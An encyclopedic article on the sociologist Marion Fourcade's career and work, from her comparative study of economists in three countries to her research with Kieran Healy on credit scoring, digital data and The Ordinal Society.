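# Marion Fourcade: career and work, from the economics profession to digital technology

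## Where did Marion Fourcade train, and what posts has she held?

Marion Fourcade is a French sociologist who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Her first book, *Economists and Societies* (2009), compares the economics profession in the United States, Britain and France. *The Ordinal Society* (2024), written with the sociologist Kieran Healy, is about what happens to people when firms and public bodies continually measure, score and rank them. She has also written about oil spills, wine, business schools and the pandemic.

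Many of Fourcade's readers are not sociologists. "The Superiority of Economists", her article with Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan, appeared in 2015 in an economics journal, the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In *Marion Fourcade and historians of economics: a quiet revolution*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a historian of economics worried that sociologists of science took historians of economics for fools, then praised her first book for showing how culture had shaped economics over a century. Students of management know her for a 2011 article on how courts put a price on damaged coastlines. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organisation studies, devoted an episode to the article, *Economic Sociology & Valuation*.

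### Her two fields

Economic sociology is the study of markets, money and economic institutions as social facts, shaped by culture, law and power. For example, an economist may try to work out what a damaged coastline is worth by estimating what people would pay to keep it clean. An economic sociologist wants to know how judges, scientists and officials came to accept a particular way of calculating that value, and why their counterparts in another country used a different one.

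In *Интервью с Марион Фуркад* (2011), the Russian translation of a 2010 interview, Fourcade explained that sociology gives social order priority over individual consciousness. Economics instead begins with an individual who has a utility function, a consistent ranking of everything that person might want. She thought the two principles were very hard to reconcile, and said that economists and sociologists often fail to understand each other even when they sincerely want to.

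The field's history also includes rivalry. Economists following Gary Becker began to study the family, crime and education, which sociologists had regarded as their own ground. In *Economics as Sociology's Other (More Temperate Version)*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2009), later Fourcade's co-author, quoted her account of what came next. She argued that exchange with economics, or outright competition with it, gradually became a legitimate professional goal for sociologists. This broke a tacit division of territory dating from the time of Talcott Parsons, the dominant American social theorist of the mid-twentieth century. Her evidence was the rhetoric of the founding papers of the "new" economic sociology.

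Comparative-historical sociology explains how institutions came about by comparing a few countries over long periods. Statistics are little help with only three or four cases, so the researcher has to know each country well and infer from the contrasts what mattered. Fourcade's favourite example is Frank Dobbin's *Forging Industrial Policy* (1994), a study of the railway age in the United States, Britain and France. She said it particularly influenced how she compares countries, and it covers the same three she chose for her study of economists.

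Fourcade values comparison for showing exactly where countries differ and how the parts of a single country fit together. She conceded in the interview that a lazy reader could reduce her work on oil spills to the finding that France and America are very different places. She argues that even something as technical as assessing damages for a spill depends on the whole set of principles by which a society deals with nature.

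Fourcade does not much like the label "economic sociologist" in the usual sense of someone who studies markets and organisations. In 2010 she preferred to call her work a comparative sociology of knowledge and politics, with economics as the case, and admitted that having to teach economic sociology had drawn her closer to studying markets. That description fits the first half of her career better than the second, when credit scores and digital firms became central to her work.

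### Education

By her own account, Fourcade went into sociology almost by default. Her real strengths as a student were literature and philosophy, but she feared they would confine her to teaching, so she took a double degree in economics and sociology, which seemed to leave more options open. She enjoyed both subjects. In economics she liked macroeconomics best, where a few equations could account for very large events, though she later decided that she had mostly loved the mathematics. Sociology was messier, but it seemed to her to give a more believable picture of the world. She told her interviewer that she kept up both until it was no longer practically or intellectually possible.

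The economists who interested her most were Albert O. Hirschman, Amartya Sen and János Kornai, who all taught at Harvard, at the heart of the profession, but did not write like mainstream economists. She wrote her master's thesis, in an interdisciplinary social science programme, on Hirschman, whose disregard for the borders between disciplines she admired. It led her to think about where the limits of acceptable economics lie, which is a sociological question about economists. Decades later, in *The fly and the cookie*, Fourcade (2017) still drew on his history of the eighteenth-century belief that commerce makes people gentler.

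Fourcade went to the United States in 1992. She says she would never have considered it if her husband, a French engineer who later became an economist, had not been going there to study. Harvard had rejected her first application, but her school in France ran a visiting programme at Harvard, so she came as a visitor, took classes with the first-year doctoral students and applied again. Her new proposal was about fiscal sociology, the social study of taxes and public spending, and the supply-side movement in American economics, whose members argued that lower taxes would raise output. Harvard offered her a full fellowship.

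That proposal changed after she discovered the political sociology of economic ideas at Harvard, through Theda Skocpol, Margaret Weir and others. She became absorbed in why some economic ideas reach government policy and others do not. For a while she studied how the United States organises its supply of professional expertise and the role of neoliberal think tanks in spreading ideas. Being French, she wondered whether France had anything similar. That side question grew into what she called a titanic labour on the historical and institutional foundations of economic knowledge, at first in four countries and eventually in three.

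Orlando Patterson chaired Fourcade's dissertation committee, and Skocpol and Libby Schweber were its other members, according to *Marion Fourcade-Gourinchas*, Harvard University's alumni entry under the surname she then used. Fourcade credits all three, along with Yasemin Soysal, with her taste for comparative and historical work, and so with the design of the thesis, which covered three countries, combined historical documents with interviews of working economists, and treated the profession's institutions and ideas as one subject. She does not think she could have written such a thesis in France. It is harder to say how much each teacher contributed, though Skocpol's contribution is the clearest because the question about ideas and policy came out of her part of the field. Fourcade mainly recalls Patterson's support during her first year, before he became her adviser, and mentions Schweber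 only as one of the group.

John Meyer, a sociologist at Stanford, had a more distinct effect. Fourcade moved there in 1996 with her dissertation unfinished, and he became a sort of unofficial second adviser. He thought her study was too narrow and argued that her three countries were examples of the rise of economics all over the world. She began gathering data on every country she could, recording when each acquired economics departments, an economists' association, a finance ministry and a central bank. This work led to the article "The Construction of a Global Profession".

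Meyer's suggestion is hard to reconcile with the thesis it was meant to improve. If economics is spreading everywhere as one profession, national differences should matter less and less, but Fourcade concluded, as she summed it up in 2010, that the discipline has a separate history in each country despite scientific exchange across borders. She continued to pursue both lines of thought. She also said that Meyer and Dobbin had made her approach more "culturalist". She had started from the work of the historical institutionalists, who explain policy by how a country's institutions developed, and she came to give more weight to shared beliefs. At Stanford she also began a long collaboration with Evan Schofer, then a graduate student. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* includes two 2016 articles they worked on together, both comparing how people do politics in different countries.

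By 1998 she was at Princeton, where Dobbin, Viviana Zelizer, Paul DiMaggio and Michèle Lamont were rebuilding economic sociology around the connection between culture and the economy. Fourcade had read Zelizer's *Pricing the Priceless Child* in her first year as a student. She first saw it as a superb history of a change in how society values children, and only later as a theory of where economic value comes from. At Princeton she also met Healy, who was also a graduate student.

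Harvard awarded Fourcade a PhD in June 2000 for her three-country thesis, "The National Trajectories of Economic Knowledge". Harvard's record lists the thesis title and the committee, and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Marion Fourcade* lists the same university and year. The ranking site Academic Influence, in its entry *Marion Fourcade*, mistakenly credits her with a master's degree and a doctorate from the University of Chicago.

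Fourcade was also influenced, after her doctorate, by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Some years before the 2010 interview, she went back to his work and his study of the housing market. She found the economists' explanation, that supply meets demand, rather mysterious. Bourdieu looked at the relations among sellers and the relations among buyers, and argued that the two structures correspond, so that a given type of house tends to go to a given type of household. Fourcade thought this was the only convincing sociological explanation of how supply and demand match. It also made her impatient with American economic sociologists, who in her view had studied hardly anything but production. She and Healy included consumers' tastes, and the marketing aimed at them, in the research they were doing on credit for poorer Americans.

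### Posts

Fourcade taught at New York University and Princeton before joining the Berkeley sociology department in 2003, according to her biography on Harvard's alumni page. The Institute for Advanced Study gives the same year for Berkeley. The Harvard page also lists an assistant professorship at Berkeley as her "initial placement", which can't be right if she had already taught elsewhere. The department was probably counting her first lasting appointment, but this is a guess, because Harvard gives no dates or ranks for the earlier jobs.

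Fourcade was an associate professor when the Russian translation of her interview came out in September 2011. By October 2012, when she spoke at a conference in Moscow, she was a full professor with a second affiliation at Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, according to the abstract of *Interview with Marion Fourcade*.

Her connection with Paris continued through MaxPo, the Max Planck-Sciences Po Center on Coping with Instability in Market Societies, where she has been an associate fellow. In 2013 MaxPo published a discussion paper on moral categories in the financial crisis by Fourcade, Philippe Steiner, Wolfgang Streeck and Cornelia Woll. In 2014 it published "The Superiority of Economists", which later appeared in an economics journal. The Max Planck Society also lists her as an external scientific member of its Institute for the Study of Societies, a title for scholars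 whose main post is elsewhere.

She has been a visiting professor in the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. Her project there was on social stratification and morality in the personal data economy. It was mostly theoretical, but also used interviews and observations she had been conducting in the San Francisco Bay Area since 2013.

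At Berkeley, her main post outside the department has been director of Social Science Matrix, a research institute that brings the university's social scientists together. The university described it in a 2025 job notice, *Senior Researcher/Program Manager, Social Science Matrix*, as a framework for cross-disciplinary projects by more than 500 social scientists on the campus and beyond. Matrix also houses the Berkeley Economy and Society Initiative, a centre for political economy with a programme on finance and democracy. Much of Matrix's public activity consists of panels on subjects such as the future of the dollar or poverty in California, and a series in which Berkeley authors discuss their new books with critics.

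Fourcade was director by September 2021, when the Platform Economies Research Network's *Conversation on "The Society of Algorithms"* (2021) introduced her by that title. She still held the post on 5 May 2026, when she joined the computer scientist Benjamin Recht to discuss his book, according to Social Science Matrix's *Matrix Podcast*. Matrix's notices for its events in September and October 2026 list speakers and moderators but no director, so they don't show whether she has stayed on.

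### Offices and prizes

The Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics (SASE) is an international scholarly association that grew out of its founder Amitai Etzioni's objections to neoclassical economics. He believed that it made false predictions, relied on an indefensible theory of human nature and morally harmed the people who learned it. In *SASE's First 30 Years*, Etzioni recalled that criticism was not enough and that someone had to build a better theory, which he called socio-economics. He founded the society at a Harvard Business School meeting to launch his book *The Moral Dimension*.

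Fourcade was SASE's president by the autumn of 2015, when Fourcade and Streeck (2015), in *States and Markets*, discussed the state's relationship to the economy for a newsletter of the American Sociological Association. She ran the society's conference at Berkeley on 24–26 June 2016 (American Sociological Association, 2016). Its theme was "Moral Economies, Economic Moralities", and her presidential address there became *The fly and the cookie*. In choosing morality, she returned to the subject of SASE's founder, Etzioni. He had wanted to put morality back into economics, while Fourcade holds that every economy, including the market economy, is already a moral one.

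In 2019 she gave the annual lecture of the *British Journal of Sociology*, "Ordinal Citizenship". The journal published it in 2021 in a special issue on her work, which ended with her short piece "The Unbearable Rightness of Being Ranked".

*Economists and Societies* won two prizes in 2011. The American Sociological Association's *Selection Criteria and Eligibility* lists it as a winner of the Distinguished Scholarly Book Award, which goes to the best book by a member in any branch of sociology. Randall Collins's *Violence* also won that year. The other prize was the Ludwik Fleck Prize of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S). The winners listed in 4S's *Fleck Prize 1994* are mostly books on physics, biology, medicine and technology, so in choosing Fourcade's book the judges treated a book about economists as a study of a science.

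*The Ordinal Society* received the 2025 Zelizer Best Book Award from the American Sociological Association's economic sociology section, according to the annual review by Economic Sociology and Political Economy (2025), a scholarly community's website. Fourcade and Healy shared the award with Georg Rilinger, who wrote a study of California's energy crisis. It is named after Viviana Zelizer, whose book on the price of children Fourcade read as a first-year student without recognising it as economic sociology.

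Present evidence does not support including membership of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in this list. The academy's page about her, *Marion Fourcade*, is a two-sentence author's biography with no mention that she is a member.

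## What did she find out about economists?

Economists in different countries disagree about matters that an outsider might expect economics to have settled. *Economists and Societies* cites opinion surveys that show this, and the philosopher Daniel Little reproduces two of the questions in his review, *Disciplines of economics* (Understanding Society, 2010). In the United States, 95% of economists agreed that tariffs and import quotas reduce welfare, compared with 84% in Britain and 70% in France. 75% of American economists, but only 37% of French ones, agreed that weaker regulators, in air traffic for example, would make the economy more efficient. Fourcade attributes these differences to each country's institutions, which produced different kinds of economists.

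Fourcade had reached the core of her argument by 2001, in an article that included Germany as a fourth case. According to Understanding Society's *Who made economics?* (2013), she traced the national differences in economics to economists' relations with the state and with the political culture around them. Her claim concerns who counts as an economist, whom economists work for and which questions seem worth asking. She does not deny that economists argue rationally or that their science has content.

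### Three countries, three kinds of economist

For the book, Fourcade drew on archives, economists' own writings and 95 interviews with economists in the three countries and Germany, the earliest from 1995. She gives the interviews the most prominence in her introduction. But a historian of economics who reviewed the book for the Institute for New Economic Thinking noted that much of it is history and relies on published work by historians of economic thought. Fourcade needed such sources because the economists she interviewed could describe their own careers but had no experience of the profession in the 1890s.

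She examines three "orders" in each country. The order of learning covers how universities teach and certify economists, the administrative order covers what the state wants from them, and the economic order covers who else will pay for what they know. She does not place the countries on a single scale. For example, the gulf between France's universities and its *grandes écoles*, the selective schools that train many of its engineers and senior officials, differs in kind from the one between the Ivy League and other American universities.

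Fourcade calls American economists "merchant professionals". American universities competed with one another, and the country had no elite civil service to define economic expertise on its own terms. Academic economists defined it instead, presenting themselves as scientists with a certified and politically neutral skill. Markets are central to American political culture, so economists also sold this skill to private buyers.

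Britain for a long time had no clear test of who was an economist. Recognition within a small circle centred on Oxford, Cambridge and London mattered more than examinations or publications. Civil servants, journalists and financiers could qualify if they had experience of public life and regularly wrote memoranda about it. Fourcade calls these people "public-minded elites". In *Living in two worlds*, a review for the magazine Inside Story, Barker (2011) quotes her as saying they believed they had a "right and duty" to uphold British culture. Many went on trying to reconcile efficiency with redistribution. By her account, this type of economist reached its height between the wars and in the early postwar years, was rejected by Margaret Thatcher, and recovered under Tony Blair.

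The French label in *Economists and Societies*, "statist divisions", describes an arrangement, while the other two labels describe people. The state dominates economic expertise in France, and that expertise is split among institutions of unequal rank.

The contrast is clearest in how people become economists. In the United States they earn a doctorate, which is much the same everywhere. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) cites a 1990 survey that found graduate education "amazingly similar" across programmes. When the paper was written, most departments ranked their own job-seeking students, and a placement officer then promoted them to employers. In early January the candidates went to the profession's annual meetings for several days of interviews in hotel suites. Universities, government agencies, international institutions and private firms all recruited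 there, and the same doctorate qualified candidates for jobs with any of them.

A French student's prospects depended much more on the kind of institution that admitted them. Universities taught economics, but graduates of the *grandes écoles* could enter the state's administrative corps, which came to dominate the production of economic knowledge. Fourcade calls these officials "administrative economists". Private employers played a small part because French business had historically shown little interest in organised economic expertise. This left the bureaucracy and the universities to compete over what economic competence meant.

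Fourcade found that American economists are strikingly alike in their methods, while French economists, who are under heavier state control, work in more separate and more diverse lines of research. She called this a paradox, since one might expect the decentralised American system to produce more variety. A plausible reason is that competition for the same jobs and prestige pushes people towards the same work, while separate institutions can each protect their own tradition.

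### Do the national types hide too much?

Barker admired the book but found it curious that Fourcade ignored American critics of the dominant model, such as Thorstein Veblen at the start of the twentieth century and Lester Thurow near its end. National types do tend to obscure differences within countries. Fourcade had already addressed this general point in her 2010 interview, where she said that no country has a single school. Each has a field in which rival intellectual traditions compete while sharing some key ideas. She offered a caricature of those shared ideas, which she warned was very simplified: Americans are obsessed with growth and efficiency, the French with productivity and rational order, and the British with defining and measuring welfare.

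Her answer works well for France, where she found that economics is divided. It works less well for the United States, where she says economics is homogeneous, because one would test that claim by looking at dissenters. They may support it, if the profession stayed uniform by keeping them on its margins. But then the book needs to explain how they ended up there, and according to Barker it doesn't.

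Barker also wanted to know whether the economists' model is any good, a question Fourcade mostly leaves aside. She wanted a sociological critique that went beyond the usual complaint that economic theory doesn't fit reality. The Times Higher Education reviewer praised *Economists and Societies* highly but regretted that its account stops in the 1990s and so misses the financial crisis, which was under way when the book came out in 2009.

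How the national professions relate to the worldwide one is a harder question, which goes back to John Meyer's advice to look beyond three countries. In "The Construction of a Global Profession" (2006), Fourcade argued that economists around the world increasingly define their profession in global terms, by standards that are mainly American. A reader of Little's blog compared the article's abstract with the book, and Little agreed that the two seemed inconsistent. The sociologist Ivan Pavlyutkin raised a related objection in his Russian review *Три саги об экономике* ("Three Sagas about Economics", 2012). The book says that whatever happens among American economists now structures the field for everyone else, but he could not see how this works inside any other country.

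The 2006 article explains at least part of how a worldwide trend can work through national differences without erasing them. If two groups of economists in one country are competing for control of its central bank, the group with American doctorates and articles in American journals can use them against its rivals. American standards spread because they are useful in these local contests, which differ from country to country. The economists who win go on to reshape their national economies, and this changes what the profession can claim as its territory. Fourcade concedes that the book underdevelops the international side.

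Fourcade-Gourinchas and Babb (2002), in *The Rebirth of the Liberal Creed*, found a similar pattern in policy. Currency crises preceded the turn to free markets in Chile, Britain, Mexico and France by three to five years, but domestic institutions determined what the turn meant in each country. In Chile and Britain, unresolved conflict over wages and prices opened the state to committed monetarists from outside it. In Mexico and France, technocrats already in government presented freer markets as a necessary adjustment to the international economy.

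### The superiority of economists

In a survey from the early 2000s, 77% of graduate students in elite economics programmes agreed that economics is the most scientific of the social sciences. In "The Superiority of Economists", Fourcade and her colleagues, including the economist Yann Algan, set out to explain that confidence. The title means both that economists feel superior and that, by several measures, they hold a superior position, which reinforces the feeling.

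| Measure | Economics | Sociology | Political science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that stay within the field, 1997 | 81% | 52% | 59% |
| American professors who disagree that interdisciplinary knowledge is better than knowledge from one discipline, 2006 | 57% | 25% | 28% |
| Non-appointed members of the national association's council who come from top-five departments, 2010–2014 | 72% | 20% | 12% |

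Sociologists also cite economists far more than economists cite sociologists. Between 2000 and 2009, 2.3% of the references in the *American Sociological Review* went to the top 25 economics journals, while 0.3% of those in the *American Economic Review* went to the top 25 sociology journals. Articles in the *American Economic Review* cited Pierre Bourdieu, the most cited name in American sociology, once in that decade, while articles in the *American Sociological Review* cited the economist Gary Becker 41 times. The counts leave out books, which matter more in sociology, so they understate how much economists use it, though economists would have to cite a great many sociology books to close the gap.

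The survey answers are weaker evidence. The pollsters approached 100 professors in each field and 44% of the economists replied, so the 57% figure is based on about 44 people. The contrast with finance professors is still striking, since fewer than 10% of them rejected the interdisciplinary view.

Economists also earn more. In 2012 the average salary for teaching economics in American higher education was $103,000, against $76,000 for sociology. The best-paid tenth earned $160,000 in economics and $118,000 in sociology. Consulting income comes on top of that.

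The article argues that economics is hierarchical. Graduates of the top five economics departments made up 57.6% of authors in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which Harvard edits, and 45.4% in Chicago's *Journal of Political Economy*. The equivalent figure for the *American Journal of Sociology* was 35.4%. Fourcade and her colleagues see two possible causes, agreement among economists and control by an elite, and think each strengthens the other. Agreement on what good work is makes it easy for a small elite to enforce the standard, and an elite that runs the journals can maintain that agreement.

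Many economists would explain the same numbers differently, saying that the top departments publish more because they have the best people. Some make a similar case for the whole discipline. Richard Freeman wrote in 1999 that economics attracts stronger students than neighbouring fields, judging by graduate entrance test scores. Edward Lazear credited the field's success to a rigorous language that strips away complexity. Fourcade and colleagues reply that class, gender and race strongly shape differences of this kind between fields. They answer the claim about top departments more directly, by comparing journals. Harvard authors wrote 14.9% of the articles in their own university's journal between 2003 and 2012, while Chicago's sociologists wrote only 1.4% of the papers in the *American Journal of Sociology*, which their university edits. So a journal edited at a university doesn't have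 to favour the university's own researchers, though one sociology journal is a small basis for comparison.

Economists have also measured their field's insularity. In "Inside Job or Deep Impact?" (2020), Joshua Angrist and four co-authors found that other disciplines were citing economics more than before, largely for its empirical work, and that economists had become more likely to cite the other social sciences. This counts against treating insularity as a fixed trait of the field. The citation figures don't measure pay or show who runs the journals.

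Fourcade and her colleagues found that economists draw on other fields selectively. References to mathematics in five leading journals peaked in the mid-1970s and then almost vanished, while references to finance kept climbing. Business schools hired economists in large numbers over the same period. Authors at these schools wrote 3.2% of the papers in the *American Economic Review* in the 1950s and 17.9% in the 2000s, while government economists nearly disappeared from the journal. Fourcade and her colleagues connect the move to business schools with higher pay and different politics. They cite a study by Luigi Zingales that found papers on executive pay were more likely to be favourable to it when at least one author worked at a business school. This is a correlation, which could arise because people who approve of high executive pay prefer to work in business schools.

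In *Economics*, a conference keynote subtitled "the view from below", Fourcade (2018) suggested that economics may be the most reviled social science because it is the most influential. Economists help decide how much unemployment a society will tolerate or how to deliver clean water, and such choices are moral as well as technical. The public also remembers the crises that economists missed but never sees the ones they averted. She pointed out that sociologists and political scientists had failed just as badly to foresee the collapse of communism. She also mocked her own discipline for using economics as a straw man for years.

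In the same volume of the *Swiss Journal of Economics and Statistics*, Monika Bütler (2018), an economist, defended the field against its critics in general. She cited the economist Aymo Brunetti's point that an unforeseen crisis does not make a science unreliable, and that economic reasoning has often led to accurate predictions and useful policy. Fourcade could accept most of that. Her more serious criticism, taken from Friedrich Hayek, was of the belief that experts can know a society well enough to steer it. She noted that both Keynesians and free-marketeers had held this belief.

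### The price of an oil spill

In the same lecture, Fourcade argued that part of economists' authority comes from money, which turns unlike things into comparable numbers. "Cents and Sensibility" (2011) is about a case where this conversion is especially hard. In March 1978 the tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and lost about 220,000 tonnes of oil. The Exxon Valdez spilled roughly a sixth as much in Alaska in March 1989, but cost its owner far more. Exxon agreed in 1991 to pay the federal and Alaskan governments $900 million in a civil settlement. The French claimants won about $85 million in 1988, which appeals and interest had raised to some $200 million by 1992.

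The French had sued Amoco in Chicago, so American courts dealt with both spills, but the French and the Americans put a value on nature in different ways. For Alaska, economists used contingent valuation, asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Interviewers described the spill to a sample of American households and asked how much they would pay in a one-time extra tax to prevent another like it. The median answer was about $31. Multiplied by about 90 million households, this gave $2.8 billion, a total that included people who would never go near Alaska. The case was settled before any court could rule on the figure.

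The French claims were mostly for clean-up costs and the losses of people who made their living from the coast, such as fishermen and hoteliers. To value the damage to nature, French experts estimated how much marine life the oil had killed and put a price on it. The judge rejected this part of the claim as too speculative.

Fourcade's explanation is that the two countries were pricing different things. In 2010 she said that a thing's monetary value depends partly on how people have already defined it, and that "nature" means something different in each country. Americans could treat the Alaskan coast as a wilderness that belonged to the whole nation and was valuable because it was untouched. People lived and worked on the Breton coast, so the harm there was largely to them. Each definition called for its own experts and technique, and the technique led to the sum.

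Culture can't explain the whole difference in dollars. In the eleven years between the two spills, American law had become more receptive to claims for damaged natural resources, including claims based on surveys. Exxon also settled, with criminal charges pending, while Amoco fought its case to the end. The comparison is more convincing as an explanation of why each side chose its method.

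## What did she and Kieran Healy argue about scoring and ranking people?

Healy is an Irish sociologist, now at Duke University. Fourcade thinks that both being foreigners helped their friendship at Princeton, and they shared an interest in morality, judgement and classification in the economy. By her account, he brought an English-speaking empiricism and she brought a habit of retreating into French theory. Twenty years later, she said, each new piece felt more like the product of one mind than two. Each also led a project that fed into the joint work. One was a statistical study of credit scores and inequality, and the other used interviews to find out how firms gather and circulate digital data.

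### From morals to credit scores

Their article "Moral Views of Market Society" (2007) starts from the work of Albert Hirschman, the subject of Fourcade's master's thesis. Hirschman had sorted theories of the market into three groups, based on whether they held that markets civilise people, destroy the bonds between them, or are too feeble to do much of either. Fourcade and Healy added a fourth group, "moralized markets", for research that treats markets as moral projects. They used "morality" to mean whatever a group defines as good or bad, a definition Fourcade repeated a decade later. This lets a researcher study how people learn from a market who deserves what, without deciding whether what they learn is right.

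They then turned to consumer credit. *Classification Situations* (Fourcade and Healy 2017, first published in 2013) builds on Max Weber's idea that people belong to the same class when their position in a market gives them similar chances in life. Sociologists had mostly applied this idea to jobs and property, but Weber also mentioned creditors and debtors. A classification situation is a position in a scoring system, such as a credit rating, that affects a person's chances in life. Unlike a class position in the usual sense, it arises where people borrow and buy, and firms create it through formal and often secret procedures.

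American lenders once turned away whole neighbourhoods, usually because of race. Federal laws of 1968, 1974 and 1977 banned this, and officials endorsed credit scoring as a fairer method because it relied on a person's own record. Access widened between 1989 and 2007, as the share of households with a bank account rose from 85% to 92%, and from 56% to 75% in the poorest fifth. But lenders who use scores can charge risky borrowers more instead of refusing them. Fourcade and Healy argue that much of the inequality therefore shifted from who can borrow to what borrowers pay.

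### Two borrowers

Suppose two people with the same income each take out a five-year, $20,000 car loan. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| | First borrower | Second borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 780 | 600 |
| Annual interest rate | 6% | 18% |
| Monthly payment | $387 | $508 |
| Total interest | $3,199 | $10,472 |

Each can spare $550 a month until their rent goes up by $100, leaving $450. The first borrower can still pay, but the second is $58 short every month and starts missing payments, which the lender reports. The first borrower's score might rise to 790 while the second's falls to 540. Next time, the bank asks the second borrower for 25%, or refuses, leaving them to turn to a payday lender. The two had the same income and the same rent increase, but their records now make only the first look reliable.

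A bad credit report can hurt people beyond borrowing, because employers and landlords also look at credit reports. In *Seeing like a market*, Fourcade and Healy (2017) cite the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas, who argues that such uses feed back into later scores. Someone who loses a job offer over a bad report has less money to repair it.

In the example, the higher rate itself causes the default. People with low scores may well default more often, as a lender could argue, but that doesn't by itself show that the higher rate is fair. We would need data on actual loans to know how often the rate causes the default.

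Fourcade and Healy also think classification situations matter most where credit is plentiful and the welfare state gives households little to fall back on. By their figures, the United States had about 5.2 credit cards per adult, Britain 1.4 and France 0.17. In a 2009 federal survey, 38% of Americans who had a bank account but also used expensive "fringe" lenders relied on those lenders for basic expenses.

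### A good record as capital

"Seeing Like a Market" extends the argument from credit to digital records of every kind. Fourcade and Healy say that organisations follow a "data imperative" to collect all the data they can, often before they know what to do with it. The reasoning draws heavily on the work of John Meyer, Fourcade's unofficial adviser at Stanford. He and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many procedures because others expect them to, whether or not the work requires it.

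Fourcade and Healy argue that a good record works like a form of capital for the person it describes. Pierre Bourdieu had used "cultural capital" for the tastes and manners, learned mostly at home, that help a person move among the powerful. Fourcade and Healy's form comes from digital traces and brings better prices, better service and more trust. In 2017 they mostly called it "übercapital" but said "eigencapital" was equally apt, and they adopted the second name in the book. It refers to eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which statisticians use to reduce many measurements to a few main dimensions. Sauder (2025), in *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy. The Ordinal Society*, quotes the book's definition: "A vector of information that summarizes your situation and value across many features".

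Eigencapital differs from a classification situation. A compulsive gambler may have very little eigencapital and still be worth a lot to a casino, and Fourcade and Healy note that companies pay high prices for lists of such people. They also describe how a petrol station in a poor part of Oakland declined Fourcade's credit card, which worked a few minutes later in Berkeley. The card company's fraud system was, in effect, predicting where someone like her would shop. But they concede that übercapital was still mainly a possibility, because most firms held only fragments of information about each person's life.

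### The fly and the cookie

In her 2016 presidential address to SASE, Fourcade asked how firms make money from people's moral feelings. Her title refers to the fake fly that Schiphol airport put in its urinals. Men aimed at it, and spillage fell by 80%. She uses the term "alignment" for this kind of design, which steers people towards the wanted behaviour without orders or penalties.

She then imagined a urinal that keeps score. If accuracy turned out to predict reliability, lenders and employers would pay for the results, and the men who missed could be as much a source of profit as those who hit. Finally, she imagined that the fly plants a tracker, like a web cookie, which follows the man out of the airport and reports what he does next. Fourcade calls this last regime unhingement, because the profit comes from people's wandering desires and habits, including their weaknesses. Her real-world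 example is the Las Vegas slot machine, which its designers tune to keep gamblers in their seats.

The lecture improved on the joint work's account of why people take part. The sociologist Michel Callon had argued that market devices turn people into the calculating individuals of economic theory. Fourcade accepted that people calculate more, but pointed out that a firm often earns more when its customers don't calculate. Engineers and marketers she interviewed in Silicon Valley praised big data in public but told her privately that they dreaded what they had unleashed. Many closely policed their own children's time online.

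### The Ordinal Society

In *The Ordinal Society*, Fourcade and Healy say that people gave up much of their data freely, even eagerly, out of hope, convenience or sociability. A free search engine or fitness app feels like a gift, and users give data in return, with little idea of what it is worth. They call this the Maussian bargain, after the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who studied gift exchanges in which every gift creates an obligation to give something back.

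Fourcade and Healy's account is gentler than Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, in which firms appropriate people's experience. In *Every Relevant Detail*, a long review for the *Michigan Law Review*, Salomé Viljoen thinks it is also more accurate. She cites their history of Facebook's "Like" button. The company introduced the button in 2009 to turn written congratulations into something it could count. Users then asked for more buttons to express other feelings, and the company learned a little more about them from each one.

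Fourcade and Healy use TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for Xbox players, as their model for ranking and matching. TrueSkill updates every player's rating after each game and puts the best players on a public leaderboard. It also uses the ratings to find opponents of similar ability, so that most people get a good game. In a video game, the designer decides what winning means. Fourcade and Healy argue that firms now use the same method for dating, work and credit, where losing does more harm and it is much less obvious what should count as winning.

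The results of scoring look deserved because they are based on a person's own behaviour. People with good scores have an easier life and readily conclude that they deserve it, while people with bad scores pay more and are also blamed. But behaviour also reflects what has happened to a person's group. A scoring system that doesn't use data on race can still pick up the effects of generations of discrimination and present them as individual conduct.

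"Ordinal Citizenship", the title of Fourcade's 2019 lecture and of the book's last chapter, applies this to social rights. The British sociologist T. H. Marshall described how citizens gained civil rights, then political rights, and finally social rights such as education and welfare, which they held as members of the community. In an ordinal society everyone is still supposed to be included, but on terms that depend on how each person is measured. Bonnamy explains in *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society* that Fourcade and Healy expect little from the usual remedies of teaching people to manage their scores or adjusting the algorithms, because these leave in place the structural inequalities that produced the scores.

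The book also describes a change in how people see themselves. Early internet users often used pseudonyms, but Facebook made it normal to use one's real name and present an authentic self. People also learned to search for their own answers instead of trusting experts. Fourcade and Healy think this encourages an ideal of the sovereign individual who owes little to the state or any group. They call its most powerful representatives "self-organization men", very rich people who can bend the rules of ranking systems in their favour. For example, Elon Musk had engineers at Twitter promote his posts when he felt they weren't getting enough attention.

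### Is there any way out?

Fourcade and Healy end the book by saying that life in the ordinal society "may well be unbearable". Sauder wished he could find a flaw in that assessment. Several reviewers in two 2025 journal symposia asked what anyone could do about it.

In *Tales of light and darkness*, Fourcade and Healy (2025) answered four reviewers. Michelle Jackson had observed that such a thorough critique implies a remedy, either reform or revolt. Hatim Rahman, who studies how workers cope with the algorithms of online labour platforms, wanted more about how people can use such tools for their own ends. Fourcade and Healy replied that people often challenge particular systems and sometimes get them abolished, but that resisting ranking in general is harder because people like using these systems and each is busy improving their own position. They drew on work by a third reviewer, Juan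 del Nido, about Uber's arrival in Buenos Aires, where it was hard to outlaw a service so many people wanted.

This explains why a mass revolt against scoring is unlikely, but it understates the role of governments. In 2017, Fourcade and Healy wondered whether Europe's new privacy laws were the start of a counter-movement. Chorev (2025) argued in *The digitalizing process* that the book neglects regulation and the differences between jurisdictions, and so makes the outcome look more inevitable than it is. She also doubted that fine-grained identities destroy solidarity, since Black Lives Matter began from the experience of African Americans and welcomed many others. In their reply, Fourcade and Healy agreed that nothing about the ordinal society was inevitable, and named the web's turn to advertising as the decisive moment. On regulation, they said only that governments had had limited success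 in curbing the technology companies, and they did not address Black Lives Matter.

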